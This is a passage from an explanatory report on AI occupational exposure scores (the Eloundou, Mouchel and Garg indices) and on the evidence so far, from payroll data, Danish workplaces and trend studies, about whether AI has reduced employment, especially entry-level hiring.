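About 30% of US workers are in occupations with no observed exposure. Steele and Cruz's scores, by contrast, never reach zero, because Steele and Cruz assume that AI could take over 5% of any task that people haven't brought to Claude. For the tasks people bring most often, they assume 80%. Both figures are guesses, so the ranking of occupations is more informative than the percentages.

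The newest indices broadly agree that analytical desk work is highly exposed and physical work is not, but they agree much less about which desk work is more exposed. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), which measures exposure through reinforcement learning, found a correlation of about 0.92 between its scores and Eloundou and colleagues' β. When it removed the tasks it rated too physical for AI, the correlation fell to around 0.4. Some fall is normal when a comparison covers a narrower range of tasks, but this one is large. Much of the apparent agreement between indices may come from the low scores they all give physical work.

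### How the method decides who is exposed

Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, measured how much these choices matter. They had seven openly available models rate 18,796 occupation-task pairs, assuming a 2026 AI agent that can browse the web and use office software. They then counted the US workers in occupations that score above 0.5, varying only how much credit they gave to tasks that need added software or image interpretation.

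| Credit for those tasks | GPT-4's 2023 ratings | New ratings | New ratings, fitted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 million | 13.9 million | 8.6 million |
| Half | 36.2 million | 39.0 million | 30.1 million |
| Full | 74.1 million | 48.7 million | 45.0 million |

The same 2023 ratings can therefore give a total of 5 million exposed workers or 74 million, depending on how much credit we give to software that doesn't exist yet. The new ratings are less sensitive to that choice because they put only 12% to 24% of tasks in the disputed group, compared with 41% in GPT-4's ratings. Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle how much credit is right. Someone planning next year's retraining courses has good reason to give little, while someone advising a 16-year-old might give a lot.

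The estimate also depended on what the models were given and told to do. With only the task and the rating rules, their ratings put 69 million workers above the line. That number fell to 39 million when the models also had news reports, research summaries and facts about the workplace, and had to break each task into steps and identify the one that takes up most of the time.

The exposure scores of individual occupations changed a lot between GPT-4's ratings and the new ones fitted to Claude use. Paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86, and market research analysts from 0.50 to 0.89. Court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21, and general paediatricians from 0.48 to 0.05. Scores fell most in jobs that involve physical work or responding to people in real time. The lowest-paid fifth of workers had the largest proportional fall, with the share above the line dropping from 4.7% to 0.5%. In the highest-paid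 fifth, the share rose from 34% to 38%. A retraining programme that used the new scores would send more of its money to well-paid people.

Some evidence suggests that the new ratings are better. When two tasks were both rated feasible by GPT-4 but people use Claude for only one of them, GPT-4's ratings pick out that one about 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The new ratings do so 64% to 67% of the time. But people also use Claude for many tasks that the new ratings call unexposed, often because AI can draft the paperwork for a job that mainly involves other work. This isn't necessarily a mistake in the ratings, because people can use AI for a task without it halving the time the task takes.

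### Asking models for evidence

In May, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) objected in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* that GPT-4 had rated tasks from whatever it absorbed in training, with no evidence that anyone could inspect. The November study developed this argument. In the May paper's tests, more than 20% of the labels that models gave without such evidence changed when only the temperature did, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Fewer than 1.6% changed when the models had news articles and research summaries to work from. Where the two methods disagreed, human and AI judges preferred the evidence-based label in over 72% of cases.

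Consistent labels can still be wrong, and news reports are a doubtful guide to what AI can do, since they cover office software far more than nursing or plumbing. In the November results, adding evidence mostly lowered the scores and did little to improve the ranking of tasks, which weakens the case for using it. The better ranking came from using several newer models and updated rules. Mouchel and colleagues did not count the pairwise comparisons they had run while developing the new index, because they had hand-picked the tasks.

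Their demand that researchers repeat the ratings regularly is more convincing. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Exposure Scores* that policy studies still rely on the 2023 scores, although Eloundou and colleagues were open about the scores' limits. *AI Exposure Scores* also reports that when Yin and colleagues applied the same 2023 rules with three newer models, average exposure under one model was 3.6 times as high as under another. An update with a single new model could therefore show a large rise or fall in exposure that came mainly from the choice of model.

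### Substitution and assistance across countries

All of these scores describe American jobs, and researchers often apply them unchanged to other countries. Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, used a language model to assess 18,797 tasks separately for each of 124 economies. The model classified each task by whether existing technology could feasibly take over a meaningful part of it in that economy, and whether the technology would replace workers, assist them or do both. The Atlas covers all automation, including robots and simple rule-based software.

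The exposed share of tasks ranges from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. Applying American ratings to low-income countries would wrongly classify 43% of all tasks as exposed, by the Atlas's standard, compared with 7% in high-income countries. A clerk's work processing invoices is hard to automate if the invoices arrive on paper and the office has no connected systems.

In every country in the Atlas, tasks where technology would only replace workers outnumber tasks where it would only assist them. But in roughly half of exposed tasks it could do either, so much depends on what employers choose. The poorest countries have fewer exposed tasks, but technology would only replace workers in a larger share of them. Over half of their exposed tasks involve rule-based software, which can process standard forms but doesn't help workers process them better.

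A language model's judgements about work in South Sudan are somewhat suspect, since its training data probably included much less about work there than in Ohio. Garg and colleagues therefore checked the scores against surveys of firms in countries they had left out when fitting their predictions. In 11 of 12 countries, scores adjusted for each country predicted firms' level of technology better than fixed scores did. This supports adjusting for local conditions, but it doesn't test the split between replacement and assistance, which is harder to observe.

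### Whether any score captures judgement

None of the main scores measures judgement directly. Frey and Osborne's nine ratings include negotiation and originality, which often accompany judgement, but a person can negotiate well towards a goal someone else set. Eloundou and colleagues ask whether AI saves time, but a manager who gets a report in half the time still has to decide what to do about it, and that decision may be no easier. Eloundou and colleagues also noticed that GPT-4 and the human raters tended to have trouble rating tasks where rules or customs call for human oversight, judgement or empathy.

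Gupta and Kumar try to account for judgement by lowering the exposure scores of tasks that involve unusual cases. They cut a score by 20%, but only if the task's description contains phrases such as "judgment call" or "novel situation", which O*NET seldom uses. They apply a similar penalty to tasks that involve dealing with people, but one of the paper's own examples, consulting clients to resolve problems after a sale, doesn't receive it because the description lacks the right keyword.

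Records of use don't show whether people leave a decision to AI. Steele and Cruz report that making decisions is among the most common work activities for which people use ChatGPT. These people could be letting it decide or asking it for objections to a plan they have already chosen, and the records would show a decision-making task in both cases.

Disagreement between raters may be more informative than the scores themselves. The scores from Yin and colleagues' three models differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental and physical work. Lund and colleagues suggest that these are the jobs where unwritten knowledge, relationships and judgement matter most. If so, an average score for supervisors hides the most useful information, which is how much the models' scores differ.

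*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* may come closest to the evaluators' idea of judgement. A desk job that AI can't easily learn through reinforcement learning is likely to lack clear, fast feedback. That could be one reason the paper's scores match the 2023 ratings so poorly once physical tasks are excluded. Writing a strategy paper is a likely example of a task the two would score differently, because a model can halve the typing time but nobody finds out for years whether the strategy was good.

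## Whether exposure has shown up in employment

Among the youngest workers in the United States, employment has clearly fallen fastest in the occupations with the highest exposure scores, as it would if the scores predicted job losses. The pattern is not clear among older workers, and researchers disagree about how much of the decline among the youngest AI has caused. In Denmark, workplaces that adopted chatbots have not cut jobs any more than workplaces that didn't.

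### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most closely watched evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million US workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of those firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by Eloundou and colleagues' β score and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

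| Workers | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Whole sample | +6% |
| Most exposed group of occupations, all ages | +4% |
| Aged 22–25, two most exposed groups | −11% |
| Aged 22–25, three least exposed groups | +10% |
| Aged 35–49, two most exposed groups | +10% |

Employment of young workers in exposed occupations is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with that in less exposed occupations (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers in the same exposed occupations show no comparable gap.

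The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young workers into exposed occupations since 2022. Young workers already in those occupations have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs over the same period. The pattern may differ in California, where *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) follows unemployment insurance claims. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe its results as suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed workers with degrees.

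How people use AI in an occupation also matters. In occupations where automation's share of Claude use was one standard deviation higher, employment of 22–25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less. The effect shrank steadily with age, and augmentation had no such effect. This pattern is some of the better evidence that AI is involved, because a general slump in office work wouldn't obviously produce it.

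Base pay hardly changed with exposure. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that graduates with the most exposed degrees had 13% lower initial earnings and a 5-point fall in employment. Part of the drop in earnings came from graduates moving to lower-paying sectors, so the two findings conflict less than they seem to. A computing graduate who takes a job in a shop lowers the average pay of computing graduates without lowering any programmer's salary.

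### Interest rates, over-hiring and outsourcing

Several other changes affected office work at about the same time. US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. Remote work may have made juniors harder to train and their jobs easier to send abroad, and school closures may have left new graduates less prepared.

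Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing occupations that were similar in other ways. The table covers firms with records back to 2018 and shows how far employment growth among 22–25-year-olds in the most exposed group fell below that in the least exposed group.

| Occupations matched on | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
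| Availability of remote work | 15 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points |

Interest rates explain little of the employment gap between occupations with high and low AI exposure. The occupations most sensitive to rates, such as construction, tend to have low exposure, so higher rates should have narrowed the gap. The gap also kept widening after rates peaked. However, the measure of sensitivity relies on data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how the 2022 rise affected office work.

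Over-hiring by technology firms doesn't explain the gap either, because the gap is about as large when computer occupations are excluded and only slightly smaller when technology firms are excluded. The pandemic boom did favour exposed occupations more generally. Their relative position rose by about 13 points up to mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall returned it to its 2018–19 level by November 2022. The other 17 points came afterwards, so the end of the boom explains them poorly. The correction after the boom may still matter for graduates with particular degrees. Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, thinks the new research on degrees strengthens the case that AI is a cause but doesn't rule out the technology slump.

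The test of outsourcing is less direct. If firms were sending junior work abroad, the gap should be largest in jobs that can be done remotely, but it also appears in jobs that are hard to do remotely, such as bank teller and receptionist. The economists Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job adverts, and found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to the payroll data and still found an effect of exposure, so the different data may explain the disagreement.

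Education is the most serious alternative explanation. Matching occupations on their share of graduates halves the gap, and after matching on all three characteristics, the 95% interval runs from a 19-point gap to a 3-point advantage for exposed occupations. If the pandemic left graduates worse prepared, the smaller figure is a better estimate of AI's effect. But if AI replaces what people learn at university, the adjustment removes part of the effect it is meant to isolate. We can't tell which is true from these data, because graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any of the least exposed occupations. The gap does appear in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, so worse-prepared graduates can't be the whole explanation.

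The other weakness is that ADP's clients aren't typical employers. In the American Community Survey, a large national survey, the gap from 2022 to 2024 was only 2 points, compared with 13 in the payroll sample. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 21 and 23 points. The payroll figures are therefore fairly good evidence about office industries but poor evidence about the size of any effect on the whole economy. Some of the missing young workers may also have found jobs at small firms that the sample leaves out.

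### Danish workplaces with and without chatbots

Comparing employers that adopted AI with employers that didn't can rule out the rival explanations more directly, since both faced the same interest rates. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) made this comparison in Denmark in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. In late 2024, they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, customer support specialists and office clerks. They linked the answers to official records of each person's pay and hours.

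Their method, difference-in-differences, takes the change among adopters after ChatGPT arrived and subtracts the change among non-adopters. For example, if pay rose by 8% in both groups, the estimated effect of adopting is zero. The result depends on the assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount if no one had adopted.

The estimates for pay and hours were very close to zero, and the study rules out average effects larger than 2%. Early-career employment in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark, but workplaces that encouraged chatbots didn't drive the decline. They hired and lost young workers at much the same rates as other workplaces.

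This is the best evidence against blaming AI for the early part of the decline, but it has three limits. The records end in December 2024, when agents could do much less than they can now. Also, about 40% of workers at the non-adopting workplaces had used chatbots on the job anyway. Use was nearly twice as common at workplaces with active AI initiatives, so if the effect on jobs is proportional to use, the comparison would show only about half of it. Finally, AI can reduce employment at firms that never adopt it. If a company starts translating its own documents with a chatbot, the translation agency it used to hire may cut jobs.

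Any effect on employment by 2024 was probably small, because chatbots hadn't yet saved enough time for many employers to need fewer people. At workplaces that combined encouragement, company chatbots and training, 19% of workers said AI saved them more than an hour a day. If each saved one hour and their colleagues saved nothing, that would be about 2.5% of all working time. Most users said they spent the saved time on other tasks, and some had taken on new ones, such as checking AI output.

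### Missing hires in the wider economy

The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, measured how much the mix of occupations across the US labour market changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the most threatened occupations should employ a shrinking share of workers. The lab's researchers report in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* that they found broad stability instead. A report that Fortune (2026) quoted in February reached the same conclusion and called anxiety about AI's effects on the labour market "largely speculative".

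That doesn't contradict the payroll study. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the payroll sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. Even if AI caused the whole 21-point difference in growth, the effect would be about 1.2% of all jobs (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21). The occupational mix could easily look stable while one group of workers did very badly.

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports a larger estimate from late 2026. The Burning Glass Institute, a labour research group, and RAISE US, co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, compared white-collar employment with its 2005 to 2019 growth trend and found a shortfall of 1.5 million jobs. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the shortfall to reduced hiring rather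 than layoffs. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job adverts was 3% to 8% below its recent average.

The 1.5 million figure is sensitive to the choice of trend. It is about 4.5% of the 33.4 million jobs the old trend predicts, so a slowdown in white-collar job growth of about 0.65 percentage points a year since 2019, for reasons unrelated to AI, would explain the whole gap. The timing also weakens the case that AI alone caused the decline. The decline began a month after the release of GPT-4, when few firms can have reorganised around AI, and METR later estimated that model's 50% horizon at a few minutes. The report's researchers acknowledge that interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may have contributed, but unlike the payroll study, their comparison with a trend can't separate these causes from AI.

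Unemployment figures are of limited use for measuring AI's effect on employment. A graduate who never gets a first job usually can't claim unemployment insurance, so a drop in first-time hiring barely shows up in claims. Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that claims and the unemployment rate also respond to natural disasters, seasonal trends and other economic disruptions, which makes AI's effect hard to isolate.

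Customer service is a useful case because the work is highly exposed and easy to move abroad. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, shows from the same payroll data that employment of young customer service representatives has fallen since ChatGPT's release, while employment of older ones has stayed relatively stable or grown. Moving whole call centres abroad would cut both groups, so it is a poor explanation. But a company could keep its existing staff and fill only new vacancies abroad, which would look much like automation in American data. Worldwide employment figures would help to distinguish the two, since moving a job from Ohio to Manila doesn't change the world total.

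### Why a job can outlast most of its tasks

Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* quotes the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu, who say that the tasks in most jobs "must be performed together". If one person has to do them all, the slowest task limits how much that person can produce.

If AI could instantly do 32 hours of the work in a paralegal's 40-hour week, the rest would still take eight hours. The paralegal could then handle at most five times as many cases in a full week (40/8).

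The real gain would be smaller, because AI takes some time and somebody may have to check its work. If AI did those tasks ten times as fast instead of instantly, the gain would be 1/(0.2 + 0.08) ≈ 3.6.

A fivefold gain doesn't by itself show how many paralegals will have jobs. If demand for their work also grew fivefold, employers would need just as many. The table assumes that pay stays the same, that labour is the only cost, and that customers get the full saving, so the price falls by 80%.

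| Extra sales from a 1% price cut | Total output | Workers needed, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| None | The same | 20% |
| About 0.5% | 2.2 times | 45% |
| About 1% | 5 times | 100% |
| About 1.5% | 11 times | 224% |

Radiology has been close to the bottom of this table. An ageing population wanted more scans, and Chicago Booth Review reports that some American hospitals and imaging centres have had backlogs of over a month. Preparing tax returns is probably nearer the top, since few households would file more returns if filing became cheaper.

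Higher demand protects jobs much less when the workers' labor is only a small part of what the customer pays for. If paralegals account for 10% of the cost of a lawsuit, making them five times as productive cuts the total cost by only 8%. Even if each 1% price cut raised the number of lawsuits by 1.5%, there would be only about 13% more lawsuits, and firms would need about 23% as many paralegals as before (1.13/5).

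### The O-ring argument

Unlike the bottleneck argument, which is about time, the O-ring argument is about quality. The economist Michael Kremer proposed it in 1993 and named it after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In some work, one bad step ruins the result, so the chance of success is the product of each step's chance of going right.

Suppose a legal filing takes five steps and a paralegal has a 90% chance of getting each one right. The paralegal then gets the whole filing right 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If AI takes over four of the steps and gets each right 99% of the time, the chance of getting the whole filing right rises to 86% (0.99⁴ × 0.9).

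The paralegal's remaining step has also become more valuable. Before, raising the chance of success on that step from 90% to 95% would have prevented about 3.3 failed filings in every hundred, because many of the filings would have failed at other steps anyway. Now it would prevent about 4.8. The paralegal can also spend the whole day on that step and may get better at it. An employer would have good reason to pay more for someone who does it well.

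This argument holds only if the AI is reliable. If it got each of its four steps right 80% of the time, the same improvement by the paralegal would save only about two filings in a hundred. The argument is also mainly about the value of skill, not the number of jobs, since a firm might pay one excellent paralegal more and let four average ones go.

Both arguments fail if AI also learns the last tasks. If demand stays the same, automating 80% of the hours leaves work for 20 people out of every 100, and automating 95% leaves work for five. If AI does everything, more demand creates no more work for people in that job. The O-ring argument then favours replacing the person. Once AI can do the fifth step at 99%, the paralegal is less reliable at it than the AI, and the filing succeeds 86% of the time with them and 95% without them.

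Junior jobs are probably closer to that point than senior ones. If a junior lawyer spends 90% of the week on research and drafting and a senior lawyer spends 50%, making that work instant raises the junior's possible output tenfold and the senior's only twofold. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may be automating the checkable work that used to justify hiring beginners, while experienced workers keep work that depends on unwritten knowledge. Their data loosely fit this idea. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on formal, written knowledge, but the pattern is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for education. Experienced workers did better in occupations that rely on unwritten knowledge, and that pattern holds after the same adjustment.

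### The record of the scores and the likely lag

Exposure scores have been poor predictors of total employment so far. The most exposed occupations in the payroll sample grew only slightly more slowly than average. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) checked two other scores against US data from 2019 to 2024. Occupations that scored high on a measure based on the use of Microsoft's Copilot gained jobs overall. Occupations that Frey and Osborne rated at high or moderate risk in 2013 did worse than the low-risk ones. Frey and Osborne's score therefore had some success, but the pandemic disrupted many low-paid jobs during those years, and the data end before most of the recent progress in AI.

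The scores have predicted employment better for young workers, but not well enough to guide an individual's choice of career. Early-career employment rose in about 60% of the least exposed occupations and 30% of the most exposed. Predicting growth in every occupation in the first group and none in the second would have been right about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The split between automation and augmentation is also useful, so a student comparing two equally exposed occupations should probably prefer the one where people mostly use AI to help with their work.

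Cuts in hiring take a long time to affect an occupation's total employment. Suppose people work for 40 years, and firms permanently cut each year's intake of young workers by 19%. After four years, the group aged 22 to 25 would be 19% smaller, but the whole workforce would be only about 2% smaller (4/40 × 19%). After ten years it would be about 5% smaller. The weak effect on total employment is therefore what we would expect at this stage from a real cut in entry-level hiring.

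Humlum and Vestergaard expect a lag for another reason. Firms adopting a general technology spend time on training and reorganisation before they see the benefits. Computers followed this pattern, and the shifts in American work that Autor and colleagues traced to them built up over decades. AI is spreading faster, so the lag may be shorter. A reasonable guess is two to four years between a useful tool and a visible change in entry-level hiring, and five to ten years before total employment in a large occupation clearly falls. The agents of late 2026 would then have little visible effect on employment before 2028.

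Some people forecast much faster job losses. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The shortfall for young workers in exposed occupations grew by four percentage points in the 11 months to June 2026. If it kept growing at that rate and AI were the only cause, it would reach 50% in about 2033. It may grow faster, given how quickly agents have improved, but a much faster decline would probably require firms to dismiss people as well as hire fewer. The payroll data through June 2026 showed no sign of such dismissals.
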